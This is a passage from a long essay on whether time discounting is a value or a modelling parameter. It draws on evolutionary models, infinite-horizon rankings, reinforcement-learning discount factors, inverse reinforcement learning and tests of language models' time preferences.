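This argument has some force. A person with no pure time preference (ρ = 0) and η = 2 who could earn a safe 6.9 per cent would save until their consumption was growing by about 3.5 per cent a year, doubling every twenty years. Few people save that much, but pure time preference is only one possible reason. They may also fear losing the money, or need it now for rent. And what people save for their own old age is poor evidence of how much they care about strangers in the year 3000, whose wellbeing nobody trades on a market.

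### What natural selection favours

On a mailing list in 2000, the programmer Hal Finney suggested that discounting is a rational response to the risk of loss, and that evolution has built it into our preferences over generations. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Market failure to sufficiently weigh the future*, replied that the economic argument under discussion required only that people have time preferences, wherever those came from.

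The origin of discounting matters more for deciding whether it is a value. Risk and growth can explain a person's choices without any preference for sooner, whereas evolution may explain why people have that preference. The geneticist R. A. Fisher noticed the link between evolution and time preference early. He compared population growth to compound interest and described the birth of a child as the loan of a life (Collins, 2013, *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*).

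Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, assumed that human time preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, so that no mutation changing them could spread. Suppose a mother can use some resources now or save them for her daughter to use at the same age. The daughter has only a one-half chance of inheriting any given gene of her mother's. So if the population is constant, saving the resources benefits the gene as much as using them now only if they double in a generation. This gives a discount rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2 per cent a year, and Rogers predicted that long-term interest rates would be about the same.

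Robson and Szentes (2008) showed in a comment on the paper that the prediction does not follow. A mother of 20 who saves for her newborn daughter must wait 20 years for the daughter to reach the same age, and a mother of 30 must wait 30 years. Her savings would need to grow by 3.5 per cent a year to double in 20 years but only 2.3 per cent to double in 30, so no single interest rate fits both mothers. Robson and Szentes also objected that Rogers valued all offspring alike, although a daughter who receives more resources is more likely to survive and have children.

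A later model, in Robson and Samuelson's *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2008), compares births at different ages. They show that if each person's risks are independent of everyone else's, selection favours exponential discounting at the population's growth rate plus its death rate. A woman who postpones a birth may die first, and if she survives and the population has grown, her child will be a smaller share of it. They cite estimates that annual mortality during human evolution ranged from about 1 per cent at age ten to 4 per cent at age sixty, with average population growth near zero. The model therefore predicts a discount rate of 1 to 4 per cent, but some studies of people today have estimated time preference as high as 12 to 20 per cent.

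Robson and Samuelson narrow the gap by allowing for disasters that strike everyone at once. Suppose a population grows by 2 per cent a year, but about once in fifty years a famine kills nearly two-thirds of every age group. The famines give no advantage to early or late births, but in the years between famines a woman who delays a birth falls behind a population growing at 2 per cent. Selection then favours a discount rate of 2 per cent plus ordinary mortality, even though the famines keep long-run growth at zero.

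Some hunter-gatherer groups today grow by more than 2 per cent a year. But adding 2 per cent to mortality of 1 to 4 per cent gives 3 to 6 per cent, at most half of the 12 per cent at the low end of those estimates. To reach 12 per cent, the population would have to grow by at least 8 per cent a year between disasters and so double every nine years, which is hardly possible for humans.

The model can also produce declining impatience if disasters affect some ages more than others. But the favoured discount rate then depends on a person's age, not on the length of the delay, so her preferences do not reverse.

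An evolutionary origin does not by itself discredit a preference. Rogers points out that natural selection also shaped people's preferences about mates. It presumably shaped parents' love for their children too, and hardly anyone who learns this stops counting that love among their values. Robson and Samuelson add that people inherited preferences for such things as food, shelter and status, and act on them without working out the reproductive consequences of each decision.

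Whether people have reason to correct their impatience may depend on what they inherited. Dasgupta and Maskin suppose that our urges came to reflect the typical risks of waiting, so that we respond to a safe reward as though we might lose it. If so, impatience works like a belief about danger and can be false, and someone who feels it about a safe government bond has reason to correct it. Robson and Samuelson prefer to separate preferences from the circumstances in which people act on them, and in their model selection favours discounting even when there is no risk. If people inherited that kind of preference, learning that a reward is safe gives them no reason to correct it.

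### Caring as a mental effort

Pigou's explanation was that people see future pleasures on a diminished scale. Noor and Takeoka (2026), in *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, build on this idea with a model in which caring about a later self takes mental effort. Faced with a stream of outcomes x, the agent chooses weights D(1), D(2) and so on, each between 0 and 1, to maximise

Σ [D(t) u(x_t) − φ_t(D(t))]

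where φ_t(D(t)) is the mental cost of giving period t the weight D(t). The agent then values the stream at u(x_0) + Σ D(t) u(x_t). While it has effort to spare, it raises each weight until a further increase would cost as much as it adds, so that u(x_t) = φ_t′(D(t)). A larger reward justifies more effort, so the agent discounts it less. People in experiments are also more patient about larger sums. A constant hazard does not explain this, because it reduces the expected value of large and small rewards by the same proportion.

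The 2026 paper adds a limit K to the total effort available:

Σ φ_t(D(t)) ≤ K

Once the agent reaches this limit, it can care more about one later self only by caring less about another. Suppose that $100, $200 and $300 are worth 1, 2 and 3 units of utility, that a weight of D uses up D² of the limit in any period, and that the limit, K, is 1/4. The agent can have $100 now or $300 in two periods. If it has nothing else to imagine, it can give the $300 a weight of 0.5, which makes it worth 1.5 units, so it waits.

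Now add $200 in one period's time to both options. If the agent takes the $100, it can spend all its effort on the $200, and the total is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If it waits for the $300, it must divide its effort between two later rewards. The best weights are about 0.28 on the $200 and 0.42 on the $300, for a total of about 1.8, so it takes the $100. An agent with fixed weights for each delay could not make both choices.

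Noor and Takeoka cite several experiments that fit their hypothesis. People became more impatient when they had another mental task to do, and discounted less when researchers prompted them to imagine particular future events. They also saved more after seeing computer-generated images of their future selves.

These results favour the parameter view. A woman who becomes more patient once she stops trying to remember a phone number would hardly say that her values have changed. But the model cannot be used to show that she has no preference for sooner, because it assumes she has none. In the model, the agent would give every period a weight of 1 if caring took no effort.

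Noor and Takeoka also differ from Pigou in that their agent has "a difficulty in caring about the future" rather than a mistaken view of the later pleasure. Their model is consistent with two explanations of why a picture of her older self leads a woman to save more. The picture may help her act on a concern she already had, or it may give her a new one.

### Preferences that outlive their reasons

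It is hard to say how much discounting remains after all these explanations, because they overlap. Someone who finds next year hard to imagine may also doubt that the money will arrive, and it is difficult to separate the two effects by observing her choices. Mortality and population growth leave much of the higher measured rates unexplained. Distrust, shortage of cash and limited imagination could account for the rest, or some of it could simply be a preference for sooner.

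A complete explanation of how people became impatient would not rule out that they value having things sooner. Suppose a woman learned to be impatient because she grew up in a crowded house where food disappeared if she did not eat it at once. Now she lives alone with a full fridge. If she stops hurrying once she notices that nobody will take her dinner, her impatience was a response to risk. But she may know the food is safe and still want the best part first, because she has come to value having it sooner for its own sake.

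## Is discounting a device for comparing endless futures?

An agent with no preference for getting utility sooner may still need a discount factor. If its future has no end, its total utility may be infinite, and an agent that only adds up utility cannot rank two futures with infinite totals. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) recounts that Frank Ramsey thought all generations should count equally, yet discounted in some of his calculations because many different plans otherwise reached the same infinite total. If this is what discounting is for, the parameter view looks right, because the discount factor would be a tool for comparing futures and the agent would not have to value it.

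### The go player who never plays

A commenter on LessWrong imagined a man who plans to play go in a coffee shop for ever. If he plays slowly, each game takes an hour and he wins 70 per cent of the time. If he plays quickly, each game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60 per cent of the time. A win is worth 1 unit and a loss is worth −1. An hour of slow play therefore brings 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units on average, and an hour of quick play brings 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. Quick play seems better, but over an endless future both totals are infinite.

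Then the local professional offers him lessons at 50 units a week. Each week of lessons turns 1 per cent of his remaining losses into wins, but he can't play that week. Suppose he plays quickly for 40 hours a week, which earns him 24 units. The first week of lessons costs him 74 units, 50 in fees and 24 in lost earnings, and then brings in an extra 0.96 units every week. He recovers the cost in about a year and a half and the gain continues for ever, so he should take the lessons. The same reasoning applies to every later week, because although each brings a smaller gain, an endless gain always exceeds a single cost. If he keeps following this reasoning, he will pay 50 units a week for lessons for ever and never play.

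A small discount settles both questions. With a discount factor of δ per hour, slow play is worth 0.4/(1 − δ) and quick play 0.6/(1 − δ), so he plays quickly. For the lessons, suppose he discounts at 0.1 per cent a week, or about 5 per cent a year. An endless weekly gain is then worth 1,000 times its weekly amount. After n weeks of lessons he would earn 120 − 96 × 0.99ⁿ units a week by playing, and one more week of lessons would add 0.96 × 0.99ⁿ to that. The extra week is worth taking if

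960 × 0.99ⁿ > 50 + (120 − 96 × 0.99ⁿ)

This holds until he has had 182 weeks of lessons, so he studies for three and a half years and then plays.

Only the answer to the second question depends on the rate. At 1 per cent a week he would stop after 13 weeks, and at 0.01 per cent after 403 weeks. Every further tenfold cut in the rate adds more than four years of lessons.

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, gives a simple case of the first kind. The streams 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 2, 2, … both add up to infinity, but the second is better at every time, so it wins under any discounting. The same is true whenever one stream's running total is never behind the other's. Let S(t) be the lead that stream x has built up over stream y by time t. If the discounted sums are finite and S(t) does not outgrow the discount,

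Σ D(t)(x_t − y_t) = Σ (D(t) − D(t + 1)) S(t)

If later utility never has more weight than earlier utility, no term on the right is negative, so x is at least as good as y whatever the shape of the discount curve. The lessons fail this test because, for the first year and a half, the man's total utility to date is lower with them than without them.

Nobody plays go for ever, and a constant yearly risk of death would make the player's expected total finite, just as a discount would. But Ord points out that the expected length of a future can be infinite even if the future is certain to end, because the agent may not know how low the yearly risk is. This is true of Sozou's agent, whose chance of surviving to time t was 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.1 a year, it can expect to live through 46 of the next thousand years and 115 of the next million, and the expected number of years grows without limit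 as the period lengthens.

### Ranking endless streams without a discount

Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is better than another if its running total is ahead from some date onwards. Quick play overtakes slow play at once, and a week of lessons overtakes no lessons after a year and a half. The criterion is neutral between dates in that swapping what happens in two periods makes no difference. But if the stream 1, 1, 1, … begins a period late, it becomes 0, 1, 1, …, and its running total stays one unit behind for ever. So even an agent with no time preference has a reason to begin an endless good thing sooner.

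However, overtaking leaves some pairs of streams unranked. The stream 1, −2, 3, −4, … has running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, so it never stays ahead of or behind a stream of zeros. Lauwers and Zame each proved that nobody can explicitly describe a ranking that covers every pair, ignores such swaps, and prefers one stream to another when it is never worse and is better in infinitely many periods. Proving that such a ranking exists requires the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them, so an agent could not use the ranking to make a decision.

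Long-run averages also favour quick play, by 0.6 to 0.4. But a long-run average does not depend on anything that lasts for a limited time. The streams 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, … both average 1, and so does a stream that begins with a million years of agony and continues with 1s.

Another method is to discount and let the discount shrink to zero. One stream is better than another if its discounted value is higher for every δ close enough to 1. This method ranks 1, 1, 1, … above 0, 1, 1, …, because their discounted values differ by one unit at every δ. It also ranks 1, −2, 3, −4, … above a stream of zeros, since the discounted value is 1/(1 + δ)², which approaches 1/4. The method fails for a stream in which good and bad eras alternate and each is far longer than all the earlier ones together, because the discounted value keeps switching between positive and negative as δ rises towards 1.

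Under all of these rules, another week of lessons is always better for the go player than stopping, however many weeks he has had. So there is no best plan, just as there is no largest number. This may be the correct answer. He can still choose a good plan, such as ten years of lessons, which is far better than never playing.

Ord goes beyond ranking and gives each stream an infinite number as its value. The stream 1, 1, 1, … gets the value ω, 2, 2, 2, … gets 2ω, and 0, 1, 1, … gets ω − 1. These are hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities and obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. The method gives the same ranking as overtaking, unless one makes an arbitrary choice to settle the remaining pairs. Ord concludes that it would be rash to change our values in finite cases for fear that they will not work in infinite ones. Discounting does change them,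 because if the go player adopts a rate of 5 per cent a year to decide about lessons, he must also give a toothache in thirteen years about half the weight of one today.

### What Koopmans and Diamond proved

Some theorems seem to show that an agent with an endless future has to be impatient. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) proved that a few simple conditions on preferences imply impatience for broad classes of endless consumption plans. The conditions include stationarity and continuity, which requires that a slight change to a plan never changes its rank drastically. Diamond (1965) continued this work in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, with a result he credited to Menahem Yaari. As Lauwers presents it, no ranking of all streams can be continuous while also counting an improvement in any single period as an improvement and ignoring swaps between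 periods.

Continuity has ethical content. Suppose an agent must choose between a single unit now and a tiny benefit of ε in every period for ever. If it adds up utility without discounting, it prefers the endless benefit however small ε is, but prefers the single unit if ε is zero. This jump violates continuity. An agent with discount factor δ instead switches its preference at ε = 1 − δ, so with δ = 0.999 it treats a thousandth of a unit for ever as equal to one unit now. Continuity therefore requires that a small enough benefit cannot outweigh a larger one now, even if it never ends. Someone who cares equally about all generations has reason to reject this requirement. Lauwers adds that continuity depends on how one measures the distance between two streams, and that on one measure every ranking is continuous.

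Koopmans had an ethical preference for treating generations equally, but gave it up because it conflicted with the other conditions. In his Nobel lecture he said that discounting merely denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption that would require a large sacrifice now. He called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Kenneth Arrow had a similar reason for discounting. If an investment by the first generation would benefit every later one, an undiscounted sum could require the first generation to give up almost everything, which Arrow thought morally unacceptable. Anyone who discounts for this reason is acting on a value, fairness to the people who would have to make the sacrifice.

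The theorems, like the arguments from consistency, don't determine the size of the discount. If discounting is only a device, the obvious solution is to choose a rate so low that it hardly affects anything.

Lauwers has an example in which no rate is low enough. A community that cuts its forest at a sustainable pace gives every generation 0.25 units of utility. Alternatively, n generations could cut less and get 0.1 units each, the next n could cut as much as possible and get 1 unit each, and everyone after that would get nothing because the forest would be gone. For any n, the sustainable plan is better by both overtaking and the long-run average. To compare discounted values, multiply each total by 1 − δ, so that the sustainable plan is worth 0.25. The other plan is then worth

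0.1 + 0.9q − q², where q = δⁿ

This reaches 0.3025 when q = 0.45. However close δ is to 1, some n brings q close to 0.45, so the discounter always prefers some plan that destroys the forest. A lower discount rate only postpones the destruction. With δ = 0.99 per generation, the heavy cutting starts after about 80 generations, and with δ = 0.999 after about 800.

### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

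In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Its designer often chooses the discount factor, γ, for mathematical convenience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts this tuning parameter with the economist's discount factor, which is a structural feature of a person's preferences.

One convenience is that γ keeps totals finite. If no step brings a reward greater than 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). The other concerns how a program calculates. For each situation s it stores an estimate V(s) of the discounted reward still to come, and it repeatedly updates these estimates by the rule

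V(s) ← the highest value, over the available actions, of r + γ × (expected V of the next situation)

where r is the immediate reward. In 1965 the mathematician David Blackwell proved that each round of updates shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its former size. The estimates therefore converge on the correct values wherever they start. With γ = 0.9, an error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 rounds. With γ = 0.99 it may take 459 rounds, and with γ = 1 the guarantee disappears.

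Rawat illustrates the theory with a manager who can keep or replace a bus engine. A low-mileage engine yields 1 unit per period and has an even chance of becoming a high-mileage engine, which yields only 0.2. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and provides a low-mileage one in the next period. With γ = 0.9 it is best to replace a high-mileage engine, and algebra shows the same is true for every γ above about 0.61. Replacement also gives a higher long-run average, 0.5 per period compared with 0.2 without it.

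Every problem with finitely many situations and actions has a threshold like this. The agent has only finitely many fixed policies to compare, and the difference in value between any two is a ratio of polynomials in γ, which can change sign only finitely many times. Once γ is above the last of these sign changes, raising it further doesn't change what the agent should do. The parameter view is plainly correct for these problems. The go player's problem and the forest problem have no such threshold, because each offers infinitely many plans.

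Designers don't usually know where the threshold is, and some set γ lower than the task requires. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a lower γ generally makes training more stable, even when the task involves no discounting. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls the discounted objective a "crutch" for designers who really want good long-term average performance. An agent trained with this objective neglects anything that takes much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps if γ = 0.99. Some researchers therefore maximise the average reward directly. Others keep discounting but choose γ carefully. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025), for example, relies on the fact that the best discounted policy earns nearly the highest average reward when γ is close enough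 to 1.

These designers can say that γ is set wrong because their goal doesn't include it. If a program trained with γ = 0.9 gets a lower average reward than one trained with γ = 0.99, the first setting was worse by the designer's own measure. The parameter view requires a separate standard of this kind, and an impatient woman has no designer to supply one, so any such standard has to come from her.

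### Discount factors that come from preferences

A designer may also want a program's rewards to represent everything that a person prefers. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what kind of discounting this requires and starts from seven axioms. Four are standard conditions for maximising expected utility. The fifth is that the agent doesn't care what it would do in situations that it will never reach, and the sixth is that taking an action doesn't change its ranking of plans for what follows. The seventh is a mild form of impatience, on which following a plan for the first n steps becomes as good as following it for ever as n grows. From these axioms Pitis derives

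U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected U of the next situation)

Here R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and Γ is a discount factor that can differ between situations and actions. Γ can exceed 1 for a time, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Preferences that satisfy the axioms determine Γ, and a designer who uses a constant γ may misrepresent those preferences.

Pitis describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down a level but not climb up. The agent values a life on the low path at 100, on the middle path at 0 and on the high path at 50, and it also assigns values to several plans that involve jumping. No constant γ fits all these values. If γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the other plans give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

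Another of Pitis's theorems is more favourable to the parameter view. For any γ below 1, some set of rewards gives the best policy its true value and keeps it the best. A designer could therefore choose γ for convenience and adjust the rewards to compensate. But to work out the adjustment, the designer must know the agent's true utilities, which already reflect its discounting. The adjusted rewards may also rank the inferior policies in the wrong order, which matters if the agent never finds the best one.

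*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows how preferences between lotteries can determine the discount factor, γ. Suppose history A is worth 10 units, history B is worth nothing, and an uneventful step can delay either. One lottery gives a delayed A with probability p and an immediate B otherwise. The other gives a delayed B with probability p and an immediate A otherwise. An agent with γ = 1 is indifferent between them when p = 1/2. If γ = 0.9, the delayed A is worth 9, and the agent is indifferent when p = 10/19, because 10/19 × 9 = 9/19 × 10. The paper's new axiom requires that, for any given first step, the same odds produce indifference whatever A and B are. Together with the usual conditions for expected utility, it implies that the agent maximises a sum of rewards, with the discount factor determined by those odds. Since the lotteries specify exactly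 what happens, a risk of dying during the delay cannot explain a γ below 1.

Bowling and colleagues compare two policies over their first n steps and prefer one if it is at least as good for every large enough n, much as the overtaking criterion does. They don't need γ to keep totals finite, so an agent can have γ = 1 and still compare many endless futures. How much an agent cares about later rewards is separate from how it handles infinite sums.

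### Quick wins and convenient horizons

In the LessWrong discussion of the go player, the commenter who invented him thought that discounting had no place in chess, because a win in 50 moves is as good as a win in 5. Another replied that chess programs do discount, which is why they choose a mate in twenty moves over one in a hundred. Discounting is useful here because a program that scored early and late wins equally could find a forced win and put it off at every move, as the go player puts off playing.

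Discounting is a risky way to prevent this. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw is worth 0 and γ is 0.99 per move. A certain win in 100 moves is then worth 0.37, and a certain win in 20 moves is worth 0.82. The program would give up the certain win in 100 moves for a gamble with a 50% chance of a win in 20 moves and a 50% chance of a draw, because the gamble is worth 0.41. A player who only wanted to win would never do that. A programmer can avoid the problem by making the program maximise its chance of winning and count moves only to break ties.

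The same commenter argued that limited computing power also leads to discounting, since a program that cannot look 150 moves ahead ignores whatever happens there. But the program ignores those moves because it cannot foresee them, and with a faster computer it would take them into account. An agent that gives distant outcomes little weight would do so even if it could foresee them.

In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky objected to a cruder device, which was to plan only a thousand years ahead. He had met would-be designers of artificial general intelligence who proposed this because they couldn't make their mathematics work for an infinite future. He pointed out that such a machine would be willing to blow up the galaxy, as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later. One reader replied that people don't want to live in a galaxy that will explode within a year, so a machine that served their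 wishes up to year 1,000 would prevent it. This protects the future only as far ahead as the people of that time care about. Exponential discounting has no sudden cut-off, but as Goetz's galaxy example showed, it also gives the distant future almost no weight.

In the comments, Yudkowsky told designers whose utility functions were unbounded not to build an AI with a bounded one, and accused them of destroying human possibilities "in search of cheap math". Another commenter asked why he assumed that human utility functions were unbounded. If people's concern is limited, as Shulman's is for strangers in distant galaxies, an AI with a bounded utility function could represent it accurately. But its designers would have to find out where people's concern levels off, rather than set the bound wherever it made the calculations easiest.

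## Can an agent's behaviour show whether its discounting is a value?

Goetz took the discount rate in his galaxy calculation from investment returns, and assumed that investors value discounting for its own sake. In a reply under *Rationalists don't care about the future*, the commenter Steve_Rayhawk questioned whether anyone could learn this from watching investors.

### Two investors

Rayhawk imagined agents that take market returns into account when they trade, and offered two explanations. The agents might be discounters, who value assets at each date for their own sake, in ratios that happen to match market returns. Or they might be savers, who care only about something they will buy in the distant future, and want money early so that it has longer to grow.

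Suppose the market pays 5 per cent a year and a saver wants to endow a library in thirty years. A pound invested today will grow to £4.32 by then, and a pound invested next year will grow to £4.12, so a pound today is worth 5 per cent more to the saver than a pound next year. A discounter has no such goal but gives next year's pound 1/1.05 of the weight of today's. Both would refuse £103 in a year in place of £100 now, and both would accept £110. They always make the same near-term trades, so those trades are no evidence for one explanation over the other.

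If the return fell to 2 per cent, the saver would accept the £103 and an ordinary discounter would still refuse it. But Rayhawk stipulated that the discounter's ratios match whatever returns the market later pays, so they already allow for the fall. No change in the market can then distinguish the two investors, and an observer has to judge by which explanation was more plausible to begin with. Rayhawk found neither very realistic but thought the saver came closer. The discounter's weights would also have to match the market by an extraordinary coincidence.

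Goetz answered that only exponential discounting is consistent, which doesn't help, because the saver and the discounter discount in exactly the same way.

### Changing the conditions

Only instrumental discounting depends on an agent's circumstances, so changing those circumstances should distinguish it from intrinsic discounting. Risk is the clearest example.

Suppose an impatient agent has δ = 0.95 and faces no risk. A cautious agent has δ = 1, but each year it has a 5 per cent chance of losing any reward it is waiting for. Both prefer 10 units now to 12 in four years, which each of them values at 12 × 0.95⁴, or 9.77. Both would wait if the delay were three years. The table gives the value of the 12 units to each agent after a change in the risk:

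| Change | Impatient agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.77 | 9.77 |
| All risk removed | 9.77 | 12 |
| Five percentage points of yearly risk added | 7.96 | 7.87 |

Removing the risk entirely is the best way to distinguish an agent whose discounting is a value from one that discounts only because of risk. An observer learns almost nothing by adding risk, because both agents respond to it. With the added risk, each would want about 11.1 units in a year to give up 10 now. Many agents will fall between these two. For example, an agent that discounts at 2 per cent as a value and 3 per cent because of risk will still discount at 2 per cent once the risk has gone.

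This test is often impossible to run. We can't remove people's risk of death to see how they would choose. A smaller change can help if the observer knows its size, since an agent that discounts only for risk should lower its rate by two points when the risk falls by two points. But an agent responds to what it believes the risk to be, so if the cautious agent doesn't believe that the danger has passed, it will keep taking the 10, just as the impatient agent does. Several circumstances also tend to change at once. The end of a war makes savings safer, which is a reason to discount less, but it may also lead people to expect higher incomes, which is a reason to discount more.

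The result can mislead in both directions. Someone who discounts for an instrumental reason may go on discounting after circumstances change, out of habit or because they haven't worked out what the change implies. Discounting that does change may still be a value, since some values depend on circumstances. For example, a man may love opening his presents early at Christmas and not mind waiting for anything during the rest of the year. If an agent's discounting changes with the risk, that is good evidence of an instrumental reason only if the change is about as large as the reason would require.

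### Estimating a discount factor from choices

Economists face a related problem when estimating δ from a series of choices, such as a farmer's choice of crops. Suppose a farmer will accept at most 9 units of hardship this year to improve next year's harvest. The better harvest might be worth 10 units to the farmer if δ = 0.9, or 18 units if δ = 0.5. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain that for any δ below 1 the researcher assumes, some set of utilities fits the choices exactly, as with choices between single dated outcomes.

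Researchers therefore usually choose δ in advance. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) reports that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, though studies that estimate it often find lower values.

To estimate δ, a researcher can look for something that changes a person's prospects without changing what they get now. Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Under one drug plan, patients paid 25 per cent of their costs until their annual spending reached $2,510, and then paid everything until it reached $5,726. A prescription cost the same for a patient who had spent $1,000 as for one who had spent $2,400, but the second patient was much closer to paying full price. A patient who cares about the coming months will start to cut back before reaching the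 threshold, while one who cares only about the present will wait until the price goes up.

Even this kind of evidence may not give a single answer. Abbring and Daljord construct a case with three situations and two possible actions in which δ = 0.34 and δ = 0.95 both fit the data. The choices could come from someone who cares little about the future but has a lot at stake in it, or from someone who cares a great deal about it but has little at stake. If people also give extra weight to the present, so that the weights run 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, the researcher has to find both β and δ. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that this takes at least two comparisons like the Medicare one.

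Hao and colleagues instead use assumptions about what people want. They studied crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023, and assumed that a farmer gains more from a crop when the market makes it more profitable. For fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time, this assumption put δ between 0.681 and 0.848, or a discount rate of 18 to 47 per cent a year.

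These methods estimate how strongly people respond to their prospects but don't show why, so the farmers' δ may partly reflect a shortage of cash or a fear of losing the lease.

### What she would choose if she were patient

If the parameter view is right, an observer who knows a person's discount function should be able to learn her values from her choices and then work out what she would do with a different discount function. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that her choices generally don't contain enough information for this. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward function, which assigns a value to the result of each action.

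Skalse and Abate define three types of agent, which differ in how they deal with preferences that reverse over time. In their example, an agent with the discount function D(t) = 1/(1 + t) considers a gym membership. Buying the membership is worth −1, exercising in the next period is worth −16, and the benefits in the period after that are worth 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent would rather go home.

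- A *resolute* agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naive* agent makes the same plan without foreseeing that its preference will change. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A *sophisticated* agent foresees the change and doesn't buy the membership.

With exponential discounting all three would behave in the same way.

Skalse and Abate assume that agents make some mistakes but choose better actions more often, so an observer can infer from agents' behaviour how much better one action is than another in each situation. They prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, the observer can infer only these differences, not how good the situation itself is.

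Suppose a woman gives half weight to whatever comes one period later. She can start a job now that is worth 3.5 units to her, or take a course that leads to a better job in the next period. She might get nothing from the course itself and 4 units from the better job, or she might get 1 unit from enjoying the course and only 2 from the better job. Either way, her discounting makes the course worth 2 units, so she will usually take the immediate job, and her choices won't show which possibility is true. If the course led to several jobs, watching her choose between them would show which she prefers but not how much they are all worth to her.

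If she stopped discounting, the course would be worth 4 units in the first case and 3 in the second, so she should take it in the first case and start work in the second. Anyone who wanted to remove her discounting but keep her values would not know which to recommend.

Skalse and Abate study settings where a task ends after a limited number of steps. They prove that this problem arises in nearly all such settings if the old and new discount functions weight a one-step delay differently. It arises for all three types of agent, even with unlimited observations. But watching the same person in a different setting can help. If the woman could exchange the better job for something whose value to her we knew, we could find out whether the job was worth 4 units or 2.

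### Dividing behaviour into values and planning

Real observers don't know how a person's mind turns values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever does this a planner, which includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from those rewards. More observations don't help, even in new settings, because the result holds when the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

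The dispute between the value view and the parameter view has the same form. If a woman takes one cookie now instead of two tomorrow, her reward function may favour sooner cookies, and she may plan perfectly. Or her reward function may count all cookies equally, while her planner gives less weight to later ones. She would make the same choices in either case, and also if she hated having cookies soon and her planner always chose what she liked least.

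The last explanation seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't exclude it by preferring simpler explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. A planner that always maximises some rewards and a planner that always minimises the opposite rewards need programs of almost the same length. Some of the shortest programs describe uninformative explanations, such as that the woman values doing exactly what she does in each situation. They argue less formally that any sensible account of a person's values and biases has to be longer, because it contains judgements about which of the person's actions are mistakes. Simplicity seems even less useful for choosing between the value view and the parameter view, since moving δ from the rewards to the planner hardly changes the length of the description.

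They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wanted to avoid concluding that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit must value smoking. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, they assume that hyperbolic discounting is a bias, separate from how much a person likes each outcome. With that assumption, their model can use a person's actions to calculate how probable many different combinations of likes, beliefs and discount rates are.

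In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In another test, an agent chose donuts two times out of three. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, because such discounting may lead an agent to choose donuts more often than it otherwise would. A model without this bias inferred that the agent preferred donuts, and had to treat one of the three choices as random error.

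Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain Alice's and Beth's routes, after showing them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. People gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. The model gives every agent undiscounted preferences and counts those as what the agent really wants. The ratings suggest that people make the same assumption, but not that it is correct. If Alice valued having things sooner, the model could not represent that as one of her values, whatever she did.

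Beth's detour is better evidence, since she accepts a longer walk to stop herself from acting on her later preference. But it shows only that she disagrees with her later self. Her preference for the cafe when she plans the route also depends on her discount function.

### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can examine and alter a language model's internal workings far more easily than a person's. If a model's discounting turned out to be a separate part with its own setting, it might seem to be literally a parameter.

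Language models don't always have stable discounting to examine. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models, all since overtaken by newer ones. They gave each model eight choices between a sooner reward and 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which question it would first choose to wait. From the answer they calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They also told the models to be oriented towards the future or towards the present, which could make a difference of at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini showed a difference close to that maximum. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future, grok-3 gave the same answer every time, and the smaller Llama model's answers to the same question varied widely.

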